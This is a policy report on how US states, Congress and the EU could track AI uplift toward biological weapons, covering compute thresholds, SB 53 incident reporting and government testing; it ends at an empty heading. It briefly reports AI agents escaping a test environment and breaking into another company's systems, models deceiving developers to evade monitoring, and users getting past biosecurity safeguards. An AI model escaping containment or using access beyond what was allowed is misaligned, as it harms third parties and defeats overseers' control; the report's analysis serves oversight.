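# How legislatures could track AI progress toward biological catastrophe

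## What has to be tracked, and what US law covers now

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would misuse them, and limiting the harm when that fails. Much of it involves controlling physical things, such as which laboratories may hold a given virus. But artificial intelligence, such as a chatbot that explains laboratory methods or a program that designs proteins, might make a biological weapon easier to develop without any pathogen changing hands. The same systems also speed up drug discovery and diagnosis, so few people in the field want to ban them outright.

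To guard against AI-enabled biological catastrophe, a legislature has to learn that an AI capability has changed, judge whether the change matters, and act in time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got around its models' biosecurity safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm, according to the Congressional Research Service brief *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Legislators could learn of this because Anthropic published it, but they still had to judge whether it was a warning of serious danger or a minor problem.

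The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and acting late can leave society exposed. Developers have already faced this dilemma. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

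### Two kinds of scenario

People worry about two kinds of biological harm involving AI. In near-term scenarios, AI helps a person with some training do harmful work that experts already know how to do. In catastrophic scenarios, AI helps someone cause a pandemic, perhaps with an agent that does not exist in nature. The users, the skills they lack and the scale of harm all differ, so evidence about one scenario is weak evidence about the other.

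Two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, set nearly the same thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. A second threshold covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The test for that threshold is whether the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also separates novices making known threats from experts developing novel ones, but its top tier includes any model that could run the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. *Harmonizing AI Safety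 Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' wording and found that Google DeepMind has published only a single threshold, for actors with low to medium resources.

The division is not exact. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons already includes the phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design as the long-term one, but it also lists virus design as a near-term concern.

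Two state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the bar for catastrophe much lower than most people would. According to Anterola and colleagues, they define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Both a local attack with a known toxin and a pandemic that killed millions could meet that definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles the statutory definition in separate documents. A legislator who reads that a model poses little catastrophic risk therefore needs to check which definition the writer is using.

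### The stages between an idea and an attack

Nobody gets from an idea to a biological attack in one step. In general terms the attacker has to plan, design or choose an agent, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Analysts cut the sequence up differently (Anterola and colleagues use six stages), but they agree that every stage has to succeed. That makes the arithmetic one of multiplication:

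P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at all the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance at each. The overall chance is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at two of the stages to 80%, the overall chance rises to 8%, even though no stage is certain and the other three have not changed.

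Researchers disagree about whether this should alarm anyone. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a large model trained on protein data, describes both positions. Peppin and colleagues hold that a biological tool adds real-world risk only if it can affect the chain on its own. Sandberg and Nelson calculated that easing several steps is enough to raise the chance of success, assuming that events and actors follow a power law (roughly, that a few are far larger or more capable than the rest). The multiplication supports Sandberg and Nelson on the proportional increase in risk. But if someone has, say, only a 1% chance of getting through the laboratory work, the same help with other stages raises their overall chance of success from about 0.06% to 0.16%. The proportional increase is the same, and the risk from that person is still small.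 The answer therefore depends heavily on who the attacker is, so Anterola and colleagues want separate estimates for novices, semi-skilled people and expert teams.

Different kinds of AI enter at different stages:

- General chatbots help mostly with information, which means planning and those parts of laboratory work where a person needs advice. They can collect scattered material, fit it to the user's situation and troubleshoot. Bengio and colleagues add that they can supply some of the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up at the bench.
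- Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. They matter mainly at the design stage. Developers build them for expert scientists.
- AI agents are general models with planning, memory and the ability to operate other software. They could help to join the stages together, and they can run biological tools on behalf of people who could not do so themselves.
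- Automated laboratories, some of which customers rent remotely, may in time reduce the hands-on skill that the laboratory stage demands.

The combinations may matter more than any single item. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety consortium, separates "lowering barriers to entry" from "raising the ceiling of harm." It warns that agents and biological tools working together could do both, in ways that testing each separately would miss.

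Physical obstacles remain. A design made on a computer may not work, and nobody knows until someone synthesises and tests it. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that acquiring equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures are still seriously difficult for novices. The Belfer Center agrees that these bottlenecks matter but judges that they are weakening. Either way, a legislature that tracks only what AI models can do will miss part of the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, assigns risk tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences together, and lets a tool's tier change with context. On that view, a tool can become riskier without itself changing, for instance when its developer makes it free to download.

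### Uplift, frontier models and training compute

The most common term in this debate is "uplift", the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they use AI instead of other resources. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, the physician and biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu (2025) warned that uplift increases how many users could carry out a bioweapons attack. To measure uplift, researchers give some participants an AI model and others, typically, only the internet. Law and ethics forbid the real task, so participants usually work on a harmless one that resembles it.

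The result then depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model could seem to add a lot of help compared with 2021 tools but very little compared with its predecessor. If assessors moved the baseline forward every year, a legislature could keep receiving reassuring reports while the total help available to an attacker grew.

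A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a legal definition, so laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to train the model. California's SB 53 is an example. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that is designed for generality of output, can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and was trained on a broad data set using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The total includes the original training and later modifications such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

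A developer can count compute without testing the model, but compute is a rough proxy for capability, and for biological capability in particular. Some recent gains in capability come from letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out.

The definition also leaves out most biological AI tools. A model that only designs proteins is not general in its output, so it would probably fall outside SB 53 however much computing power went into it. This gap matters because few of these tools are protected against misuse. One survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another classed 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Some large biological models can do many different tasks within their field, so they could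 arguably count as general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* makes this argument for one such model under EU law.

### The parts of an assessment mechanism

An assessment mechanism is a legal or institutional arrangement for gathering evidence about a risk, judging it and reporting the judgment to people who can act. Proposals for AI and biology vary widely, but all of them have to settle the same five questions. Pannu's recommendations to Congress illustrate these questions. They centre on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

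| Part | What it settles | In Pannu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Who must assess which risk, and how often | CAISI defines the biological AI capabilities that cause concern and revisits the list at least every six months |
| Access to evidence | What the assessor can see, and whether a developer can refuse | CAISI receives authority and resources to develop evaluations of biological AI tools, including before release |
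| Method of judgment | How evidence becomes a conclusion | Benchmarks and evaluations, set against the list of capabilities |
| Audience | Who receives the conclusion | Chiefly developers, researchers and officials |
| Required response | What must follow, and by when | Results tie to standards for reducing risk, such as withholding a model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work) |

The proposal is fairly complete on mandate and method. It would require developers to respond by taking precautions, but would give Congress no deadline for responding to CAISI's findings. That may well be the right choice, but it is easy to overlook in an otherwise detailed proposal.

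In December 2025, Pannu described an arrangement in which CAISI was already testing general chatbots for biological uplift in partnership with their developers. Developers also reported the results of their own safety evaluations to CAISI, but no federal law required them to. Access was the weak part of this arrangement, because an assessor that relies on voluntary reporting learns very little from companies that don't cooperate.

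### What federal law covers

According to the Congressional Research Service brief, updated on 16 November 2026, Congress has enacted no law that establishes broad regulatory authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. No single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity either. The only enforceable legal penalties the brief identifies are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with listed pathogens and toxins. The rest of the oversight is a mix of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the biological agent.

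Two executive policies from 2026 partly fill this gap. The White House's July policy on high-risk life sciences research covers plans to create or modify a biological agent that came out of computer modelling, if the agent meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function (broadly, changes that make an agent more harmful). It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern takes part. The November policy on screening DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools. Both policies therefore apply mainly when a design becomes physical, and neither gives Congress regular reports on what AI models can do before that point.

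According to the Belfer Center, the United States lacks five parts of a comprehensive federal regime: required security standards for model weights, review before deployment, third-party audits, incident reporting, and authority to stop a deployment. The Center also warns that overreaching rules could slow American biomedical research, which it considers a harm to national security in itself.

States have acted first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action. This report still focuses mainly on Congress because the powers that matter most for biology are federal. Congress can direct and fund CAISI, it funds much of the research that is subject to federal biosafety conditions, and it can replace state AI laws with a national one (preemption). It can also make executive policies more durable.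 A later administration can now rewrite them, as happened when the July policy replaced one from 2024. The Congressional Research Service sets out the choices for Congress: write the 2026 policies into statute, create new regulatory authority, or keep deferring to the executive branch and oversee how it carries them out.

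## Requiring AI developers to report

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government required AI developers to report on their most powerful models. President Biden imposed the requirement through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who owned the model weights and how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those findings had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

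The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. It gave no reason for the lower figure, but presumably it was because models of DNA and proteins learn from narrower data than chatbots do, and so can be among the most capable in their field with far less computing power. ESM3, the large protein model mentioned earlier, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have been a hundred times too high to cover it.

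President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the revocation as part of a wider effort to remove regulation that the administration saw as an obstacle to innovation. Companies had reported to the government in confidence, so there is little public evidence on whether the biological threshold yielded any useful information. CSIS also says the order inspired the high compute thresholds in later state bills. California, New York and Illinois all adopted the 10²⁶ figure, but none kept the lower threshold for biology.

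### The case for compulsory reports

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that developers see the evidence first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will often be more capable than the public ones, and may run with fewer safeguards. If a model became able to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, the employees or contractors testing it would probably notice first. A legislature that relied on independent researchers would find out months later.

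Reporting also requires little extra work, at least for large companies. Most already write safety frameworks and publish a "system card" (a document on a model's testing and limits) when they release a model. California's SB 53 lets developers comply by putting the required information there. Arnold and Llerena add that most of the cost of sharing this information comes from generating it.

Companies already publish a lot, but California's legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. Under voluntary reporting, companies that share information also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, according to Arnold and Llerena. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage.

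Finally, a legislature can require reports without first deciding how dangerous AI is, which it would have to do before imposing a ban or a licensing system. This matters a lot for biology, where experts disagree about how much AI adds to the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma described earlier. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, the government checks their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The state will have required some unnecessary paperwork if the risk turns out to be small, but legislators will have a record of how the risk grew if it turns out to be large.

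The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those closer to existing industry practice have become law. A practical advantage of disclosure requirements is therefore that legislatures can pass them.

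### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

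The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage it specifies come from a single incident and the model has done one of several listed things. The relevant one is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A textbook fact therefore would not count. Helping a user apply scattered facts to a particular problem probably would, though a developer could argue otherwise.

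Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report. The framework explains, among other things, how the developer sets and tests its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The transparency report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger the public from either document, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

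A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

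- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

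The first three categories require harm that has already happened, which is a serious limitation for biology. If a developer discovered that its model had guided someone most of the way to a weapon, but nobody had yet been hurt, none of the four categories would clearly apply.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the list leaves out. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met every condition of the deception category. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it because the two companies disclosed it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law,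 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. After a biological incident, legislators would also want to know how far the user got, which safeguards failed, and whether the company had missed earlier signs.

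The legislature will start receiving regular information in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised and aggregated yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. By the same date, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

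This yearly review is one of the better ideas in the act, because it gives legislators a regular reason to revisit a law that could quickly become outdated. But they have no duty to respond to it. The incident report may also contain very little, since it does not have to cover the quarterly summaries of internal risk and few events may have met the definition in 2026. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

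Whistleblowers could tell the state when a company's reports are wrong, but the act's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. A biologist on a product team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

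### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian model and take effect on 1 January 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Both also allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

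The shorter deadline may make little difference. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so a near miss that California's law doesn't cover wouldn't be covered by the other two either. The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

Audits are the more important difference. CSIS recounts that New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and that California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois kept its requirement. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These will be the first routine outside checks of frontier developers under a US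 state law.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from 2026, would require AI developers to report incidents to CAISI on California's timetable. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of an incident does not require actual harm, which would suit biology much better, although it leaves out deceptive behaviour by models. The draft would also override some state laws and introduce licensed auditors.

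### The European route

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

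A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. The description of that risk covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they could do, so it includes both scenarios set out earlier. Before releasing each model, signatories also send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, a report with their test results and their reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

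The Code sets signatories different deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories would therefore have to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California would not require.

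The EU also has a warning system that does not depend on the companies. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk group. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. But the Commission can choose whether to act on an alert, and the alert does not go to the European Parliament.

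| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

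CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. For a legislator interested in biology, it also matters that European officials receive developers' underlying reasoning, while Californian officials mostly receive summaries.

### What only a developer can see

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of biological misuse is the best available example of evidence that only a developer holds. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research on viruses or toxins that could have beneficial or harmful uses. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

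Anthropic could see plans and grant applications long before any results reached a journal. It could connect accounts that seemed unrelated, and it saw that one operator it had banned was back within days. It could also estimate how much its models had helped. In one case it judged that the help was mostly clerical, because its safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In another, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application for a user in about an hour.

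The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

Anthropic's records show what people with laboratories and funding were trying to do with its models. Capability evaluations could not have produced this information, because they measure what a model can do. An intelligence agency might have discovered some of the projects without the records, but it would have struggled to tell how much the AI had contributed.

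Still, legislators should read the disclosure with some caution, because Anthropic selected the five cases and estimated the uplift itself, and outsiders can't check either. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violation in the first half of 2026, so five case studies are weak evidence of how common biological misuse is. The company also did not conclude that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. A developer sees only what happens on its own systems, so when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't see most of what users do.

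The text of SB 53 did not require Anthropic to disclose any of this. The cases were not critical safety incidents, because nobody had been hurt. Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, before customers have had much chance to misuse it, and the quarterly summaries cover only a company's internal use. None of these duties covers misuse of a public model until it causes harm.

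Arnold and Llerena propose reporting rules that would help close this gap. They want developers to report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk, such as signs of advanced biological capability. Under such a rule, a developer would have to report a pattern of worrying biological use even if it could not show that any user meant harm.

### Companies choose what to measure

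The most common criticism of these laws is that companies decide what to test and how to describe the results. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

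The act requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. So a large developer that promises a biological test in its framework and then skips it is breaking the law.

The quarterly duty covers a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that never promised the test and assesses nothing has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum standards for assessments rewards companies for doing fewer or less rigorous ones. This is a particular danger in biology, because a good study of uplift is slow and expensive and may produce an unwelcome answer.

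Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have a reply. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and the technology changes so fast that a test written into law today could soon be useless. It is better, on this view, to let companies develop their own methods, compare the results and raise the standard as evidence accumulates. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step, and say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in company frameworks as a choice that the state still has to make. (Some of the study's authors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

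I think this is a good defence of starting with disclosure, but it depends on the government verifying what companies disclose, and SB 53 provides few ways to do that. The act gives no agency a specific power to inspect a developer or demand its underlying test results. It authorises the Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

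California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state moved from transparency to proposed standards in just over a year, which supporters of disclosure could take as proof that their approach works. However, the reports that SB 53 requires seem to have played a much smaller part than voluntary disclosure. The announcement cited a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments, and the best-known of those became public through voluntary disclosure.

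### Small biological tools

Better standards for company reports would not help with models that the laws don't cover. Compute thresholds work tolerably well for chatbots, because the most capable ones have usually needed the most training, but they work badly for biological AI tools. ESM3 falls below both the American and the European thresholds, and most biological tools are smaller still. Even a much larger tool would also have to meet SB 53's generality requirement to be covered by that law.

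California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need additional legislation. The act's yearly review of definitions is too narrow to close this gap. The Department of Technology must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development. The Department need not consider whether a small specialised model could be dangerous, and the requirement of generality is not on the list of definitions to review.

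The EU has more room to adapt. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵ operations, and the Act's criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the model must still count as general-purpose, and many protein and DNA models would not.

The simplest remedy would be to restore the 2023 order's separate threshold for biology. At 10²³ operations, it would cover ESM3 and other large biological models but exempt most academic projects. It would also miss small tools, and a small tool trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless proteins. Lowering the threshold enough to cover every such tool would also cover many university laboratories, which have no compliance staff and often publish their models openly anyway.

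Compute remains a criterion partly because it is convenient. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers could not apply a rule based on dangerous capabilities before training, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A rule based on training data might work better, because developers know in advance whether they plan to use sequences from dangerous viruses. Requiring them to report this would cover small tools without covering the whole field.

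## Testing by government bodies and licensed auditors

Disclosure laws largely let developers choose their own tests, and a developer's report is only as good as the test behind it. Several proposals in Congress would therefore have someone other than the developer run the tests, or at least check them.

A single outside tester can give every company's models the same biological tests and repeat them a year later, so legislators can compare models and track changes over time. If two companies each report that their model passed a test of their own design, a legislator can't tell which model is closer to being dangerous.

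Secrecy is another reason for governments to do the testing, and it matters more in biology than in most fields. Some of the people who know what held back past weapons programmes work for governments, and much of what they know is classified. A company without that knowledge can test whether a model answers hard virology questions but may not know which answers would help an attacker most. Government testers can use what they know and keep their questions secret, so that the questions don't guide attackers or end up in a model's training data.

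Outside testers know a model less well than its developers do, and they can test only what they are given access to. Some of their results may be classified, which would make them hard for most legislators to use.

### CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a national tester of AI models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers cover pre-release testing for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

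In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Their published reports covered biology, cybersecurity and software development. For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research tasks, and compared each model with others. Readers could learn whether the new model was better at such tasks, but not how much it would help someone build a weapon.

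The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also began without any power to make a developer hand over a model. It has nonetheless tested models from the leading American companies, some of them before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. In one study, novices were nearly five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task with help from AI as with the internet alone. (Writing a plan is a long way from carrying it out.)

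The British report mostly left out which model had achieved which result. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and legislatures can still see how fast the industry as a whole is progressing. But anonymous results don't help a legislator who wants to know about a particular model. The joint reports from 2024 name the model but cover only one point in time, so they don't show the pace of progress.

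### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

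A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for that window, but some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump had planned to sign the draft on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The main problem for biology is that the order selects models by their cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold on a classified cyber benchmark, and the order never mentions biology. A model that could stand in for an expert virologist but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The most capable general models tend to be good at both biology and hacking, so this may not exclude many chatbots, but it would exclude almost any specialised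 biological tool. Even when a model qualifies, the order does not require the government to test it for biological risk. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new framework may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which is probably the best hope of including biology.

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the 2026 order as the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far because, unlike the 2023 order, it encourages developers to share the models themselves before selling them. But the 2026 order places no requirements on developers, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report the results of certain biological tests. Its terms also bar reading the 2026 framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

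Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models, because the order provides for sharing results with them only "as appropriate". Congress is in an even weaker position, because the order does not provide for any report to it.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

The most complete plan for feeding test results into law is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in September 2025. One of its stated purposes is to ensure that Congress bases regulation on empirical testing. The programme would work like this:

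1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy sets up an evaluation programme. The department's national laboratories already do classified weapons work, which makes it a natural host.
2. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has to take part. On request, it must hand over material that can include code, training data and model weights.
3. The department runs standardised, classified tests. Its red teams (testers who play the part of attackers) must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, outside assessors also take part.
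4. Each developer receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identified.
5. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary of energy sends Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the results.
6. The secretary updates the plan at least once a year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A developer that refuses to take part is barred from deploying its model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. This is far tougher than California's law, which caps the fine at $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue that refused for a year would owe at least $365 million, or 73% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum would be under 2%, so the ban on deployment would probably be the stronger incentive.

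However, a developer that takes part could still release a model that did alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge, because the ban depends only on participation. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing a model, and does not require a test before each release. The programme is therefore a way to gather evidence, not a licensing system. Congress would have to decide what to do about a dangerous result, possibly after the model was already public.

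The bill's strength is that it would give Congress options as well as findings. The plan must analyse the test results and use them to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. It must also suggest any new agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. If the department met its deadlines, the first plan would draw on about nine months of testing. Congress would receive roughly six updates before the programme expired, but would not have to vote on any of them.

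The bill never mentions biology, so its coverage of biological risks is less secure than its supporters might assume. The department must collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which include the risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. A biological weapon would surely count as weaponisation. But it is debatable whether a lone attacker with no political cause is an "adversary" of the government, and the department could spend most of its effort on cyberattacks or loss of control. A short list of risks that the department must test for every year, including biological weapons, would ensure that biology is covered.

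The bill avoids one weakness of the state laws, since it doesn't require a model to be general in its output. It would cover a specialised biological model that was large enough, though not ESM3. Only an act of Congress could change the definition.

### Licensed auditors

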